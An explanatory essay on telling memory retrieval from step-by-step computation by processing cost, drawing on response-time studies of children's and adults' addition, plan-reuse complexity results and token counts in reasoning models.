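# Telling retrieval from computation by processing cost: response times in people and token counts in reasoning models

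## What separates remembering an answer from working it out?

People and computer programs can remember an answer or work it out. The answer often looks the same either way, so since the 1970s psychologists have measured how long people take to produce it. Researchers now apply the same idea to reasoning models, which are language models that write intermediate text before they answer. They ask whether the amount of text shows how the model reached its answer.

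A small planning problem from Nebel and Koehler's *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (1995) shows the difficulty. Three blocks are on a table, with A sitting on B and C standing by itself. The goal is a tower with A at the bottom, B in the middle and C on top. A solver may move one block at a time, and only a block that has nothing on it. Three moves are enough: put A on the table, B on A, and C on B.

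One solver works out the order of the moves from the goal and the rules. B must end up on A, but A is sitting on B, so A must come off first. C must end up on B, but B cannot move once C is on it, so B must go onto A before C moves. Another solver has met this exact problem before and recalls the three moves. Both give the same plan, so nobody reading it could tell which solver wrote it. The solvers might differ in how much time or effort they put into the plan, and in how that amount changes from one problem to the next.

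Retrieval means producing an answer, or a whole plan, by recalling a stored one that fits the problem. Computation means producing an answer by carrying out intermediate steps that depend on the problem's structure. (Computer scientists use the word more broadly, and would count looking something up in a table as computation too.)

The processing needed to work out an answer depends on structural variables, which fix how many steps the procedure takes. For a solver who derives the tower plan, the structural variable is the number of blocks that have to move; for a child who adds by counting, it is the number counted on. The processing needed to remember an answer depends on access variables, which make a stored answer easier or harder to recall, such as how often the solver has met it or how many similar answers interfere with it. Access variables come largely from the solver's past, but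 structural variables come from the problem and the procedure, so two people who derive the tower plan in the same way need the same number of steps, even if only one of them has seen the puzzle before.

A single slow answer is weak evidence of how the solver reached it, since the solver may have been distracted. Researchers therefore look at the cost profile, which is how response time or token count varies across a set of problems. A solver who works out each plan should need more time for a tower of eight blocks than for a tower of three, while a solver who recalls equally familiar plans should not. A long plan takes longer to recite, even from memory, so the useful measure is the time or tokens used before the answer begins.

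### Recall has costs of its own

Some memories take longer to reach than others, so a slow answer was not necessarily worked out. The best-known example is the fan effect, which the psychologist John Anderson first demonstrated in 1974. The more facts people have learned about something, the longer they take to recognise any one of them, and the more errors they make. Someone who knows only that the banker hit the priest will confirm it faster than someone who also knows several other things about the banker.

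One psychological account of the fan effect is that a limited amount of activation spreads from a concept to everything linked with it, so each fact gets a smaller share when there are more links. Another is that the person searches through all the stored facts about the banker. Response time would then rise with each additional fact, much as it rises with each additional step when a person counts. Rising response times therefore don't prove that the person is computing the answer. The fan effect is a matter of access because the number of competing facts depends on what the person has stored in memory, while the question about the banker is the same for everyone.

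Language models show comparable differences. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, found the fan effect in the probabilities that models assigned to their answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated what a model has stored from what it can recall. Using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that originally preceded it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage.

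Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. The gap in recall was much larger. Without writing any intermediate text, the model recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. The direction of a question also mattered. Most models were worse at naming the band that played its first gig at a certain club than at naming the club where the band first played, although both questions take the same number of steps.

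Intermediate text helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues found that the leading models could recall 10–20% of the facts only with this extra text. These results show that a model may need to write something to remember a fact, but because they are success rates, they don't show that a model writes steadily more as facts get rarer.

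Writing intermediate text can help a model recall a fact that needs no derivation. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested two explanations for this on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one experiment, they replaced the model's intermediate text with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of simple factual questions still rose from 45.7% with no text to 55.4%, which suggests that the extra processing helped regardless of the words. The real text helped more, apparently because the model was listing related facts that made the answer easier to recall. People do something similar when a name is on the tip of their tongue.

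The signature of each process is therefore the variable that cost follows. Suppose that a researcher records, for each problem, a structural variable *s* and an access variable *r*, scaled so that a higher *r* means harder recall. A simple model of the cost would be:

cost = *a* + *b*·*s* + *c*·*r*

Here *a* covers whatever every problem requires, such as reading it. If the solver computes the answer, *b* should be above zero, meaning that among equally familiar problems, those that need more steps take more time or tokens. If the solver only retrieves the answer, *b* should be close to zero and *c* above it. The relation need not be a straight line, because each extra move can multiply the work of a search. More importantly, *s* and *r* must vary independently. If every tall tower in the set is also unfamiliar, time or token use will rise with height under either process.

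### Cases in between

Many real answers involve both processes. In the simplest case, a solver works out the tower plan once, stores it, and recalls it the next day. Whether a system retrieves or computes therefore depends on the problem and the moment, and can change with practice.

A single answer can also combine retrieval and computation. A person building an eight-block tower might recall how to arrange the bottom three blocks and work out the rest. Anderson (1983), in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*, treated simple retrievals as components of more complex judgements in this way. The response time or token count for such an answer should depend on both kinds of variable, so a positive *b* would show only that some of the answer was computed.

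Adapting an old plan is the most awkward mixture of remembering and working out, and surprisingly, it can be as hard as planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler proved that this is true in the worst case, even when the old and new goals differ by a single condition. They used a simplified formal model in which a problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions with conditions and effects. Planning in this model is PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

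If there were a fast method for adapting a plan whenever one condition is added to the goal, it would also be a fast method for planning from scratch. A planner could start with an empty plan, which satisfies an empty goal, then add the conditions of the real goal one at a time and adapt the plan after each. After as many rounds as the goal has conditions, it would have a complete plan for the original problem. No fast planning method is known for the hard classes of problem.

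Adapting an old plan can be harder than making a new one if the solver must keep as much of the old plan as possible. Nebel and Koehler constructed a class of problems where planning from scratch takes polynomial time but this kind of adaptation is NP-complete, so it almost certainly has no fast general method.

Before adapting a stored plan, the solver also has to find one that fits. A plan for blocks A, B and C works for blocks P, Q and R only once the solver has worked out which block corresponds to which. The number of possible pairings grows very quickly with the number of blocks, and finding the best match is NP-hard in general. Matching is easy when the goal is a single tower but hard when there are several, even though finding a workable plan from scratch is still easy.

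The same paper reports experiments with two programs. In one, a general-purpose matching routine took exponentially longer as the number of blocks grew. When the old and new problems began with irregular arrangements of blocks, modifying the old plan sometimes took more than five times as long as making a new one. The other program saved time by reusing plans for handling email, where messages and mailboxes are different types of object and can't be matched to each other. It lost time on the blocks problems, where every object is of the same type. These results don't make reuse a bad strategy on ordinary problems. In other experiments in the 1990s, planners that replayed the reasoning behind old plans were faster than the same planners starting afresh.

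The matching result makes it harder to tell retrieval from computation. A program can take its plan from memory and still need more processing as the number of blocks grows, because the work of fitting the plan to the problem depends on the problem's structure.

### Response times and token counts

The standard measure of processing cost in people is response time, the time between the presentation of a problem and the person's answer. The proposed equivalent for reasoning models is token count, the number of tokens (word pieces) in the reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes before its answer.

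An ordinary language model produces text one token at a time and may begin its answer immediately. A reasoning model writes a trace first. Each new token depends on the problem and on everything the model has written so far, so the trace can hold partial results for later use. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek regularly restates the problem, breaks it down to reach a provisional solution, and then re-examines that solution, often several times, before answering.

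Much of this habit comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, using a template that called for reasoning followed by an answer. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Scores depended only on a correct answer and the right format, not on the length of the traces or any particular way of reasoning, yet the traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Over the same training run, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

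Part of the increase in trace length may be a side effect of the training formula rather than a sign of more computation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formula divides each attempt's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens therefore receives a quarter of the penalty per token of an equally wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. As a result, training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, while favouring short correct answers over long ones. Because models fail more often on hard problems, this bias could lengthen traces on those problems in particular. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a stronger form of the bias in a related training method.

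Besides shaping traces for step-by-step work, reinforcement learning can teach models to use their traces to recall stored facts more successfully, as *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) showed.

Researchers disagree about which process dominates in reasoning models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that they perform "approximate retrieval", with the trace acting as a prompt that makes a suitable continuation more likely. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that a model reasons as a person would. Kambhampati has in mind a model that stitches familiar pieces together, which is looser than retrieval as defined above and closer to the mixed cases.

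Any attempt to settle such a dispute by processing cost relies on one of two inferences. If cost follows the problem's structure, we can infer that the system computed the answer, but only if nothing else could have produced that pattern. Plan matching or an unlucky choice of problems might have. If cost doesn't follow the structure, we can infer that the system retrieved the answer, but only if the measure registers every step of computation. A person's response time includes silent steps, while a token count includes only what the model writes down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at solving problems without written reasoning as their initial training improves.

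## How did response times reveal how people add?

The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders began using response times to study mental processes in the 1860s, an approach now called mental chronometry. He compared tasks that he assumed differed by a single mental stage. In the simple task, a person gave one fixed response to one known signal. In the go/no-go task, several signals could appear and the person responded to only one, so they had to tell the signals apart. In the choice task, each signal had its own response, so the person also had to choose a response. Donders estimated the time needed to tell signals apart by subtracting the simple time from the go/no-go time, and the time needed to choose a response by subtracting the go/no-go time from the choice time.

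A researcher could time addition in the same way, by measuring how long people take to read a number aloud and subtracting that from how long they take to say a sum. The difference is the time spent adding only if adding doesn't change the other stages. But someone who expects to add might read the digits differently or start adding before they finish reading.

In 1969, the American psychologist Saul Sternberg published the additive factors method, which studies the stages of a task without adding or removing any. The researcher changes two features of the task and checks whether their effects on response time add up. Suppose people need 700 ms for an easy sum in clear print, blurring the digits adds 50 ms, and making the sum harder adds 100 ms. If blurring slows only the reading and difficulty slows only the adding, a hard, blurred sum should take 850 ms. A time of 950 ms would suggest that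 both changes affect the same stage. The method assumes that the stages run one after another, and that a change can make a stage longer without altering what that stage passes to the next.

Studies of arithmetic often make similar assumptions. In *Storage and retrieval of addition facts*, Butterworth, Zorzi and colleagues (2001) divided addition into identifying the numbers, finding the larger one, retrieving the sum and saying it. They assumed that each stage contributed independently to response time, and used separate tasks to measure how long the same people took to compare numbers and to say them. Their equation accounted for 71% of the variance in addition times. But because they built the equation by adding the stages together, its good fit is only weak evidence that the stages are separate.

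When a process repeats the same step, a researcher can also estimate the time per step from the slope, which is the extra time for each extra unit of work. In a 1966 experiment, Sternberg asked people to memorise a short list of digits and then say whether a test digit was on it. Response time rose by about 38 ms for each extra digit on the list, which he took as the time to check one stored digit. The time to see the test digit and press a button doesn't affect the slope if it is the same for every list.

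### Counting on from the larger number

Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, used slopes to work out how children add. Thirty first graders, about six years old, solved 21 sums with totals up to five by pressing numbered buttons. Their errors were too few to be informative, so Suppes and Groen analysed their response times.

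The study compared five ways a child might add by counting: start at zero and count through both numbers, or start from the left-hand, right-hand, smaller or larger number and count on by the other. For 1 + 4, counting through both numbers takes five steps, while starting from the larger takes one. The predicted time was a constant plus a fixed amount for each count. Starting from the larger number fitted best, with a constant of 3.26 seconds and 0.71 seconds per count, although the children's teachers didn't seem to have taught it. The evidence was thin, because only two of the 19 sums analysed included neither 0 nor 1, and the children might have had special rules for adding those numbers.

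Guy Groen and John Parkman tested the idea on a wider range of sums in 1972. As Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, describe the study, first graders saw sums up to 5 + 4 and chose an answer from 0 to 9. The best predictor of their response times was again the smaller of the two numbers. Psychologists call this the min model, after the minimum of the two numbers:

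time = base + slope × smaller number

The slope was about 410 ms per count. A child who solves 2 + 7 starts at seven and counts "eight, nine", which should add 2 × 410 = 820 ms to the base time. For 4 + 5, the child starts at five and counts four more, which should add 1,640 ms. So 4 + 5 should take 820 ms longer than 2 + 7, although both total nine. The problems 2 + 5 and 2 + 7 should take the same time even though their totals differ. A child who counted through both numbers would show neither pattern.

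The model failed for ties, sums such as 3 + 3 that add a number to itself. Children solved these faster than other sums, and larger ties didn't seem to take longer. Groen and Parkman concluded that children remember the answers to ties.

Adults gave a slope of only about 20 ms. Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017) later found similar slopes of 21 and 26 ms in *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, where 30 adults pointed to answers on a number line in two blocks of additions. Counting at 20 ms per step would mean getting through 50 numbers a second, far faster than people can say them. Groen and Parkman judged this too fast for counting and proposed that adults usually retrieve the answer, which takes about the same time for every sum, but count when retrieval fails.

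Their explanation treats the adult slope as an average of two kinds of trial. If adults retrieve the answer on 95% of trials, with a slope of zero, and count at a first grader's speed on the other 5%, the average slope is:

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 410 = 20.5 ms

This agrees with the original account, in which Groen and Parkman put the failure rate at about 5%, according to Barrouillet and Thevenot. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average slope depends on how often adults count multiplied by how slowly they do it, and neither number can be worked out from the slope alone. If adults count twice as fast as six-year-olds, they would have to count on 10% of trials to produce the same slope.

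If adults usually retrieve sums from memory and only occasionally count, most of their answers to 5 + 4 should be no slower than their answers to 5 + 0, and about one in 20 should be more than a second and a half slower. A process that took 20 ms per step would add 80 ms to every answer. The average difference would be almost the same in both cases, so individual response times are more informative than their average.

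### Why might larger sums be harder to remember?

People respond more slowly and make more errors as the numbers in a problem get larger, a pattern called the problem-size effect. It appears in multiplication as well as addition, and in adults as well as children. Many psychologists came to believe that it occurs because answers to larger problems are harder to recall, not because people count.

In a 1978 study, the psychologist Mark Ashcraft, an early critic of the counting explanation, and John Battaglia showed adults sums with answers and asked whether the answers were right. The best predictor of response time was the square of the total. Butterworth and colleagues give the study's equation as 906 ms plus 1.15 ms times the squared total, or about 935 ms for 2 + 3 and 1,165 ms for 7 + 8. Counting should make response times rise in a straight line, so Ashcraft and Battaglia proposed that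 people search a mental table of addition facts, with entries spaced further apart as the numbers grow.

The curve was weak evidence against counting. Barrouillet and Thevenot point out that the study had only 12 participants, and that the total and its square correlated at 0.966, which made it hard to tell which predicted response times better. Over all 200 completed sums, including the wrong ones, the total predicted them slightly better than its square. The task was also a poor measure of addition. Van Beek, Ghesquièr and colleagues (2014) note in *The arithmetic problem size effect in children* that people can reject a wrong answer without working out the right one, for instance because it is odd when it should be even.

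Groen and Parkman's explanation could also account for a curve. If adults' memory fails more often on larger sums, they will count more often on the sums that need the most counting, so their average time will rise more and more steeply as the smaller number grows.

Later retrieval accounts put more weight on a person's past experience with each sum. In 1986, Hamann and Ashcraft found that addition problems with larger numbers appear less often in elementary school textbooks. Children therefore practise 2 + 3 more than 8 + 7, and Ashcraft argued that the extra practice makes the answer faster to recall.

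In Jamie Campbell's account, similar sums interfere with each other because a problem also brings to mind the answers to neighbouring problems, which compete with the correct answer. Larger numbers are harder to tell apart in people's sense of magnitude; eight and nine, for example, seem closer together than one and two. The neighbours of 8 + 7 therefore compete more strongly than those of 2 + 3.

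Robert Siegler traced the interference to children's mistakes. His *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (1988) describes a computer simulation that links each sum to several answers with varying strength. The sum 5 + 3 is linked to 8, but also to 6, 7 and 9, because a child who miscounts strengthens the link to a wrong answer. When the simulation attempts retrieval, it picks an answer with a probability that depends on the strength of the link. It states the answer if the link is strong enough, and otherwise chooses a strategy again. Sums with one dominant link, such as 2 + 1, need fewer attempts and so take less time.

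These accounts show how an access variable can imitate a structural one. In the equation from the previous section, cost = *a* + *b*·*s* + *c*·*r*, let *s* be the smaller number and *r* the difficulty of recalling the sum. Suppose that *r* rises by an amount *k* for each unit of *s*, as the textbook counts suggest it might. A researcher who plots response time against the smaller number alone will then measure a slope of:

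*b* + *c*·*k*

An adult who never counts has a *b* of zero, but *c*·*k* could still be 20 ms, so the adult slope is compatible with both occasional counting and pure retrieval.

Measuring how often people meet each sum only partly helps. Ashcraft and Christy found in 1995 that textbook frequency accounted for 15–25% of the variance in college students' addition times. Butterworth and colleagues add that, among sums with the same total, people are fastest on ties and sums with a zero, which are not the most frequent. In Siegler's account, the two kinds of variable are also causally linked. Sums that need more counts lead to more mistakes in childhood, and those mistakes slow retrieval years later, so giving everyone equal practice wouldn't remove the link.

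Experimenters can break the link by using material people have never seen. In alphabet arithmetic, people first solve problems such as A + 2 = C by counting through the alphabet, and after enough training they recall the answers without counting. Jane Zbrodoff used such problems in 1995 to vary practice and interference separately. Some people learned overlapping problems, such as M + 2, M + 3 and M + 4, while others learned problems with no letter or number in common. According to Barrouillet and Thevenot's summary, the problem-size effect appeared when unequal practice and interference occurred together, and Zbrodoff traced it to retrieval. The experiment shows that memory alone can produce the effect, but can't establish that it does so in ordinary addition.

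### Averaging over strategies

Researchers who fit one line to many response times assume that everyone uses the same strategy. Suppes and Groen warned that their fits would be worse if children used different strategies. Groen (1967), in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, set out to model each child separately and described the earlier study as a pilot in which "nothing was conclusively proved".

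Modelling each child separately doesn't solve the problem if a child switches between strategies. In *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987), Siegler gave sums to children in kindergarten, first grade and second grade, timed them, and asked how they had solved each one. Their response times, averaged over all trials, rose in a straight line with the smaller number, as the min model predicts. But the children reported counting on from the larger number on only 36% of trials. They described five strategies in all, and most children used at least three.

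Siegler then sorted the response times by reported strategy. On trials where children said they had counted on from the larger number, the min model accounted for 86% of the variance in response times. For every other reported strategy, it accounted for less than 40%. The children's reports were therefore informative about how they had solved the problems, and the min model correctly described some trials but not how children add in general.

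Average response times can be misleading partly because children used different strategies for different problems. They tended to retrieve the answer, which is fast, when both numbers were small, and to count from one, which is slow, when both were large. This would make the average time rise with the smaller number even if no child counted on from the larger.

Adults also mix strategies. In *Selection of procedures in mental addition*, LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996) asked 16 adults to solve all 100 sums of two numbers from 0 to 9 and to report how they solved them. The adults reported retrieval on more than 80% of small sums, but on only 47% of non-tie sums above ten. On the rest they used slower procedures, such as turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5. LeFevre and colleagues concluded that these procedures were the main cause of the problem-size effect. When people reported retrieval, response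 times still rose with problem size, though much less and not very regularly. Barrouillet and Thevenot caution that the irregularities could be noise, because each adult solved each sum only once.

These reports imply that adults work out answers far more often than Groen and Parkman thought. If adults count on 15% of small sums, for example, a slope of 20 ms means each count takes about 130 ms, roughly three times a first grader's speed.

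People who went to school in different countries may also show the problem-size effect for different reasons. In earlier studies of single-digit multiplication, adults educated in China said they almost always retrieved the answer from memory, while adults educated in North America said they sometimes retrieved it and sometimes calculated it. Both groups were slower on larger problems, but the effect was smaller in the Chinese group. In *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries*, Prado, Lu and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 27 adults educated in China and 26 educated in the United States. Larger problems increased activity in areas associated with the sounds of words more in the Chinese group, and in an area associated with calculation more in the American group. This fits the earlier self-reports, although the location of brain activity is only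 indirect evidence of how people solve a problem.

Strategy reports also have weaknesses. Siegler describes young children who said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. Prado and colleagues note that, according to critics, the experimenter's instructions can influence what people report. People who expect a question about their method might also work out an answer they would otherwise have recalled. Michel Fayol and Catherine Thevenot have argued that practice can make a calculation as fast as retrieval. If so, people may sincerely report remembering an answer that they worked out.

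## Can fast counting pass for remembering?

Psychologists agree that children first add by counting and that practice makes them faster, but disagree about what practice changes. Most think children come to remember the sums and stop counting. Others think people go on counting, at least for the smallest sums, until they do it too quickly to notice. Either way, an adult answers 3 + 2 in under a second and says the answer just came to mind.

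### A race between memory and counting

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) gave the first view a mathematical form. In this theory, each time someone solves a problem, they store a separate memory of it, called an instance. When they meet the problem again, they start recalling every instance at once, along with the original procedure, such as counting. Whichever finishes first supplies the answer. Practice only adds instances. The more there are, the sooner the fastest one is likely to be recalled, even though neither counting nor the recall of any single instance speeds up.

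To work out how much sooner, Logan assumed that recall times follow a Weibull distribution, which can take the lopsided shape typical of response times, with many fast answers and a few very slow ones. The probability that one instance takes longer than a time *t* is:

exp[−(*t*/*w*)^*c*]

Here *w* sets how long recall takes overall and *c* sets the shape of the distribution. (This *c* has nothing to do with the one in the cost equation.) The fastest of *n* instances takes longer than *t* only if all of them do. If their times are independent, the probability of that is the expression above multiplied by itself *n* times:

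exp[−*n*·(*t*/*w*)^*c*] = exp[−(*t*/(*w*·*n*^(−1/*c*)))^*c*]

The result is the same distribution as before, with *w* multiplied by *n*^(−1/*c*). Every recall time shrinks by that factor, so the mean and the standard deviation do too. This is a power law, so the gains from practice are largest early on and then get smaller.

Suppose *c* is 2 and a single instance takes 800 ms to recall on average, with a standard deviation of 418 ms. With four instances, the factor is 4^(−1/2), or one half, so the mean falls to 400 ms and the standard deviation to 209 ms. With 16 instances, they fall to 200 ms and about 105 ms. Each halving takes four times as much practice. The total response time also includes the time needed to read the problem and give the answer, so it cannot fall below that.

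Other theories of skill also predicted that average times would follow a power law, but only Logan's predicted that the standard deviation would shrink with the same exponent. In his experiments with words and with letters, the curves fitted about as well when the mean and standard deviation had to share an exponent as when each could have its own. The psychologist Timothy Rickard later found that people practicing invented arithmetic problems relied entirely on memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem, but that the power law held only within each strategy, not across all the trials together. This result is evidence against Logan's version of the race, but it still fits the idea that memory takes over.

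The race also explains how a structural variable's effect could shrink without anyone counting faster. Logan simulated procedures with fixed average times of 350, 400 or 450 ms, each racing against memory. On the first presentation of a problem, response times for the slowest and fastest procedures differed by 97 ms. By the 32nd, the gap was 15 ms, because most answers were coming from memory. If the slowest procedure had four more steps than the fastest, the slope would fall from about 24 ms per step to about 4 ms.

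### Adding letters

Nobody knows how many times an adult has seen 3 + 2, so Logan tested the theory with alphabet arithmetic, the letter-counting task that Zbrodoff later used. In this task, the experimenter controls how often people see each problem. Logan's participants judged whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true. They practised with ten letters, either A to J or K to T, and added 2, 3, 4 or 5 to each. They saw every equation 72 times over 12 sessions.

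People new to the task typically take 400–500 ms longer for each extra letter they have to count, about the same as first graders adding numbers. By the 12th session, the extra time per letter was close to zero. In a 13th session, participants switched to the half of the alphabet they had not practised, and the extra time returned to about 400 ms per letter. After thousands of trials, they were hardly any faster at counting through new letters, so they seemed to have learned the answers to particular problems.

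The experiment shows that practice can remove a slope, but how it does so is less clear. Several participants said that they had deliberately memorised the problems with a 5, which needed the most counting. Gordon Logan, a pilot participant, remembered G + 5 = L by his own initials. Response times on the problems with a 5 started falling faster after about 24 presentations. If people memorise the longest counts first, the overall slope will flatten even while they are still counting on the other problems. The final session also changed both the problems and the stretch of alphabet, so someone who had learned to run quickly through the first half of the alphabet might still be slow in the second.

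### Counting without noticing

Instance theory implies that adults should show the least sign of counting on the sums they have practised most. Barrouillet and Thevenot tested this on 91 adults, who solved each of the 16 sums of two numbers from 1 to 4 six times. For sums of two different numbers, response times rose almost linearly with the total, by about 20 ms per unit. Groen and Parkman had found the same slope in adults and judged 20 ms per unit too fast for counting.

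Barrouillet and Thevenot thought this judgement was hasty. Silent counting takes about 150 ms per number, but people might be able to run through a familiar sequence without saying each number to themselves. Researchers had estimated that people take about 40 ms per word to scan a list they have only just learned, and adults know the number sequence far better than such a list.

For 15 of the 91 adults in the study, response times hardly rose with either number. These people were also the fastest, averaging 629 ms, compared with 761 ms for the 44 whose times rose with both numbers. This suggests that some adults remember even the smallest sums rather than count, and that remembering is quicker for those who can do it.

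The study had two gaps: the participants didn't report their strategies, and they might have adopted an unusual method because they saw only four different numbers. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, gave 90 students in Geneva all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, again six times each. A week later, the students solved every sum once more and said how they had done it. The main analysis covered 51 students who reported retrieving almost every sum with a total up to ten. Their response times followed the total for some kinds of sum but not for others:

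| Kind of sum | Examples | Extra time per unit of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Two different numbers from 1 to 4 | 2 + 1, 3 + 4 | 47 ms |
| 1 and a number from 5 to 9 | 6 + 1, 1 + 8 | 7 ms |
| Ties up to 5 + 5 | 2 + 2, 4 + 4 | 8 ms |
| Other sums with totals from 7 to 10 | 2 + 6, 5 + 4 | −5 ms (not reliably different from zero) |

The pattern is hard to explain by practice or interference. Children learn the smallest sums first, meet them most often and make the fewest mistakes on them, so these should have had the flattest slope. Occasional counting doesn't explain it either, since memory would have to fail sometimes on 3 + 2 but never on 3 + 6.

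Uittenhove and colleagues proposed that adults solve the smallest sums by an automatic form of counting. For 3 + 2, a person pictures three items and moves one step along the number sequence for each, then pictures two more and takes two more steps, arriving at five. At 47 ms a step, this takes about 235 ms, and the person is aware only of the result. People can hold only about four items in the focus of attention, so the procedure works only if neither number is larger than four. For most other sums, adults would have to retrieve the answer.

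Individual differences fit this account. Among the 51 students, the third with the lowest working-memory scores had a slope of 70 ms on the smallest sums, compared with 29 ms for the third with the highest scores. The two groups had similar slopes on the other kinds of sum. A small delay at each step would add up over several steps and make the slope steeper, but it wouldn't affect the slope if the answer came in a single step.

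### Does anything change at four?

In *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, Chen and Campbell (2017) argued that these response times don't show automatic counting. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) replied to some of their objections in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*

One objection is that sums with the same total can take different times. The proposed procedure takes five steps for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so they should take equally long, but the 51 students averaged 795 ms for 1 + 4 and 843 ms for 2 + 3. More generally, once Chen and Campbell had allowed for the total, the smallest sums that included a 1 were 51 ms faster than the rest. The reply didn't address this.

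Chen and Campbell also denied that there is a boundary at four. Among sums without a 1, response times rose steadily by 45 ms per unit as the total went from 5 to 8, a range that includes sums such as 2 + 6. They fell only at totals of 9 and 10. Earlier studies had found that people are unusually quick on sums that make ten, and Chen and Campbell suggested that people might also be faster on sums that make nine because nine is close to ten.

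Thevenot and Barrouillet answered that the boundary disappears only if one ignores totals of nine and ten. In this study, sums that made ten were no faster than sums that made nine. Totals of 11 took about 300 ms longer than totals of ten, though they should also have been faster if being close to ten helped. (The reply mistakenly gives the difference as almost three seconds.) For sums with a 1, times rose up to a total of five and then varied irregularly.

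The published times for all 90 students show why the two sides can read the same data differently. On the sums in the last row of the table, the students averaged 959 ms for totals of 7, 1,035 ms for 8, 1,011 ms for 9 and 997 ms for 10. The slope is near zero because the times rise and then slowly fall, and the figure for 7 is based on only two sums, 2 + 5 and 5 + 2. Whether there is a boundary at four depends on whether the totals of 9 and 10 are exceptions.

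### Can interference produce the same line?

Chen and Campbell used a computer model of Jamie Campbell's 1995 interference account to show that retrieval could produce a straight line. In the model, competing sums inhibit each other until one is active enough to supply the answer, and this takes more rounds of processing for larger sums. The model does no counting, but its predictions for the 12 smallest sums correlated at 0.964 with the students' response times.

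However, the model doesn't predict the flat region. Thevenot and Barrouillet pointed out that it implies a similar slope for the larger sums, but the measured slope there was −5 ms, or 1 ms without the tens. Chen and Campbell had anticipated this objection and argued that the flat region isn't real. Across all totals from 3 to 17, the times for sums that students said they had retrieved rose almost linearly, by 40 ms per unit. The model can account for faster times on the tens because it treats them as a special category, but Chen and Campbell gave no mechanism that would make the nines faster too.

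Neither account therefore fits all the data. Interference doesn't predict the flat region unless the nines are an exception, and automatic counting doesn't predict that 1 + 4 is faster than 2 + 3. The model also didn't reproduce the general advantage of sums with a 1, although Chen and Campbell thought treating those sums as another special category might fix this.

They also questioned whether the 51 students had retrieved the answers. The students had solved each sum six times before anyone asked about their strategies. Someone who counted slowly in the first session might have remembered the answer by the second, and the analysis would then have treated their earlier counting as retrieval. The students were indeed slow, averaging 821 ms on the smallest sums, compared with 716 ms in Barrouillet and Thevenot's study and 729 ms among 100 adults in Canada. A few slow trials could create a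 slope on the smallest sums, but they don't easily explain why the slope disappeared on larger ones, where slow counting should add even more time.

Another disagreement was partly a misunderstanding. Chen and Campbell said there was no evidence that seeing a digit automatically brings to mind that number of items for digits up to four but not for larger ones. Thevenot and Barrouillet replied that they had never claimed this. Their reply adds no evidence for their theory, but it clarifies what the theory claims, which is that the steps run automatically once a person has decided to add and can hold each number in the focus of attention.

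### Does practice carry over to new sums?

Practice offers a test that doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. Practising 4 + 3 should make people faster at 3 + 2 if they use the same counting procedure for both, but not if they recall a separate answer for each. Campbell and his colleagues have repeatedly found no such benefit for sums without a zero. Practising 0 + 3 does speed up 0 + 8, presumably because people solve both with the same rule.

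The test would be of little use if practice at counting never carried over to new problems. In two experiments with 48 people each, Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2016, *Transfer of training in alphabet arithmetic*) found that practice at counting through the alphabet made people faster on problems they had not practised.

The lack of transfer in ordinary addition is probably the strongest evidence against automatic counting, and Thevenot and Barrouillet didn't discuss it in their reply. It isn't decisive, because people count through the alphabet slowly and can get much faster, while adults who have added small numbers for decades may already be as fast as they can get. Chen and Campbell objected that adults do speed up when they meet the same small sum a second time, but they might be reading the familiar digits faster rather than adding them faster.

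In another test, Fayol and Thevenot found in 2012 that people solved additions and subtractions 40–60 ms faster when the operation sign appeared 150 ms before the numbers, but that multiplications didn't benefit. People can't retrieve an answer before seeing the numbers, so Fayol and Thevenot concluded that people were using the early sign to prepare a procedure. Chen and Campbell repeated the test with 144 Chinese and Canadian adults and found a benefit for multiplications and ties as well. Both sides believe that people retrieve the answers to ties, so an early sign can evidently help without any counting.

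### Following the change through childhood

If memory replaces counting as children grow up, the brain areas that respond to problem size in young children should stop doing so, but if counting becomes automatic, they should keep responding. In *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues (2023) scanned 128 people while they added small numbers: children aged 8–9, 11–12 and 14–15, and adults. The researchers found the areas where activity rose with problem size in the youngest group, many of whom still count deliberately, then examined the same areas in the older groups.

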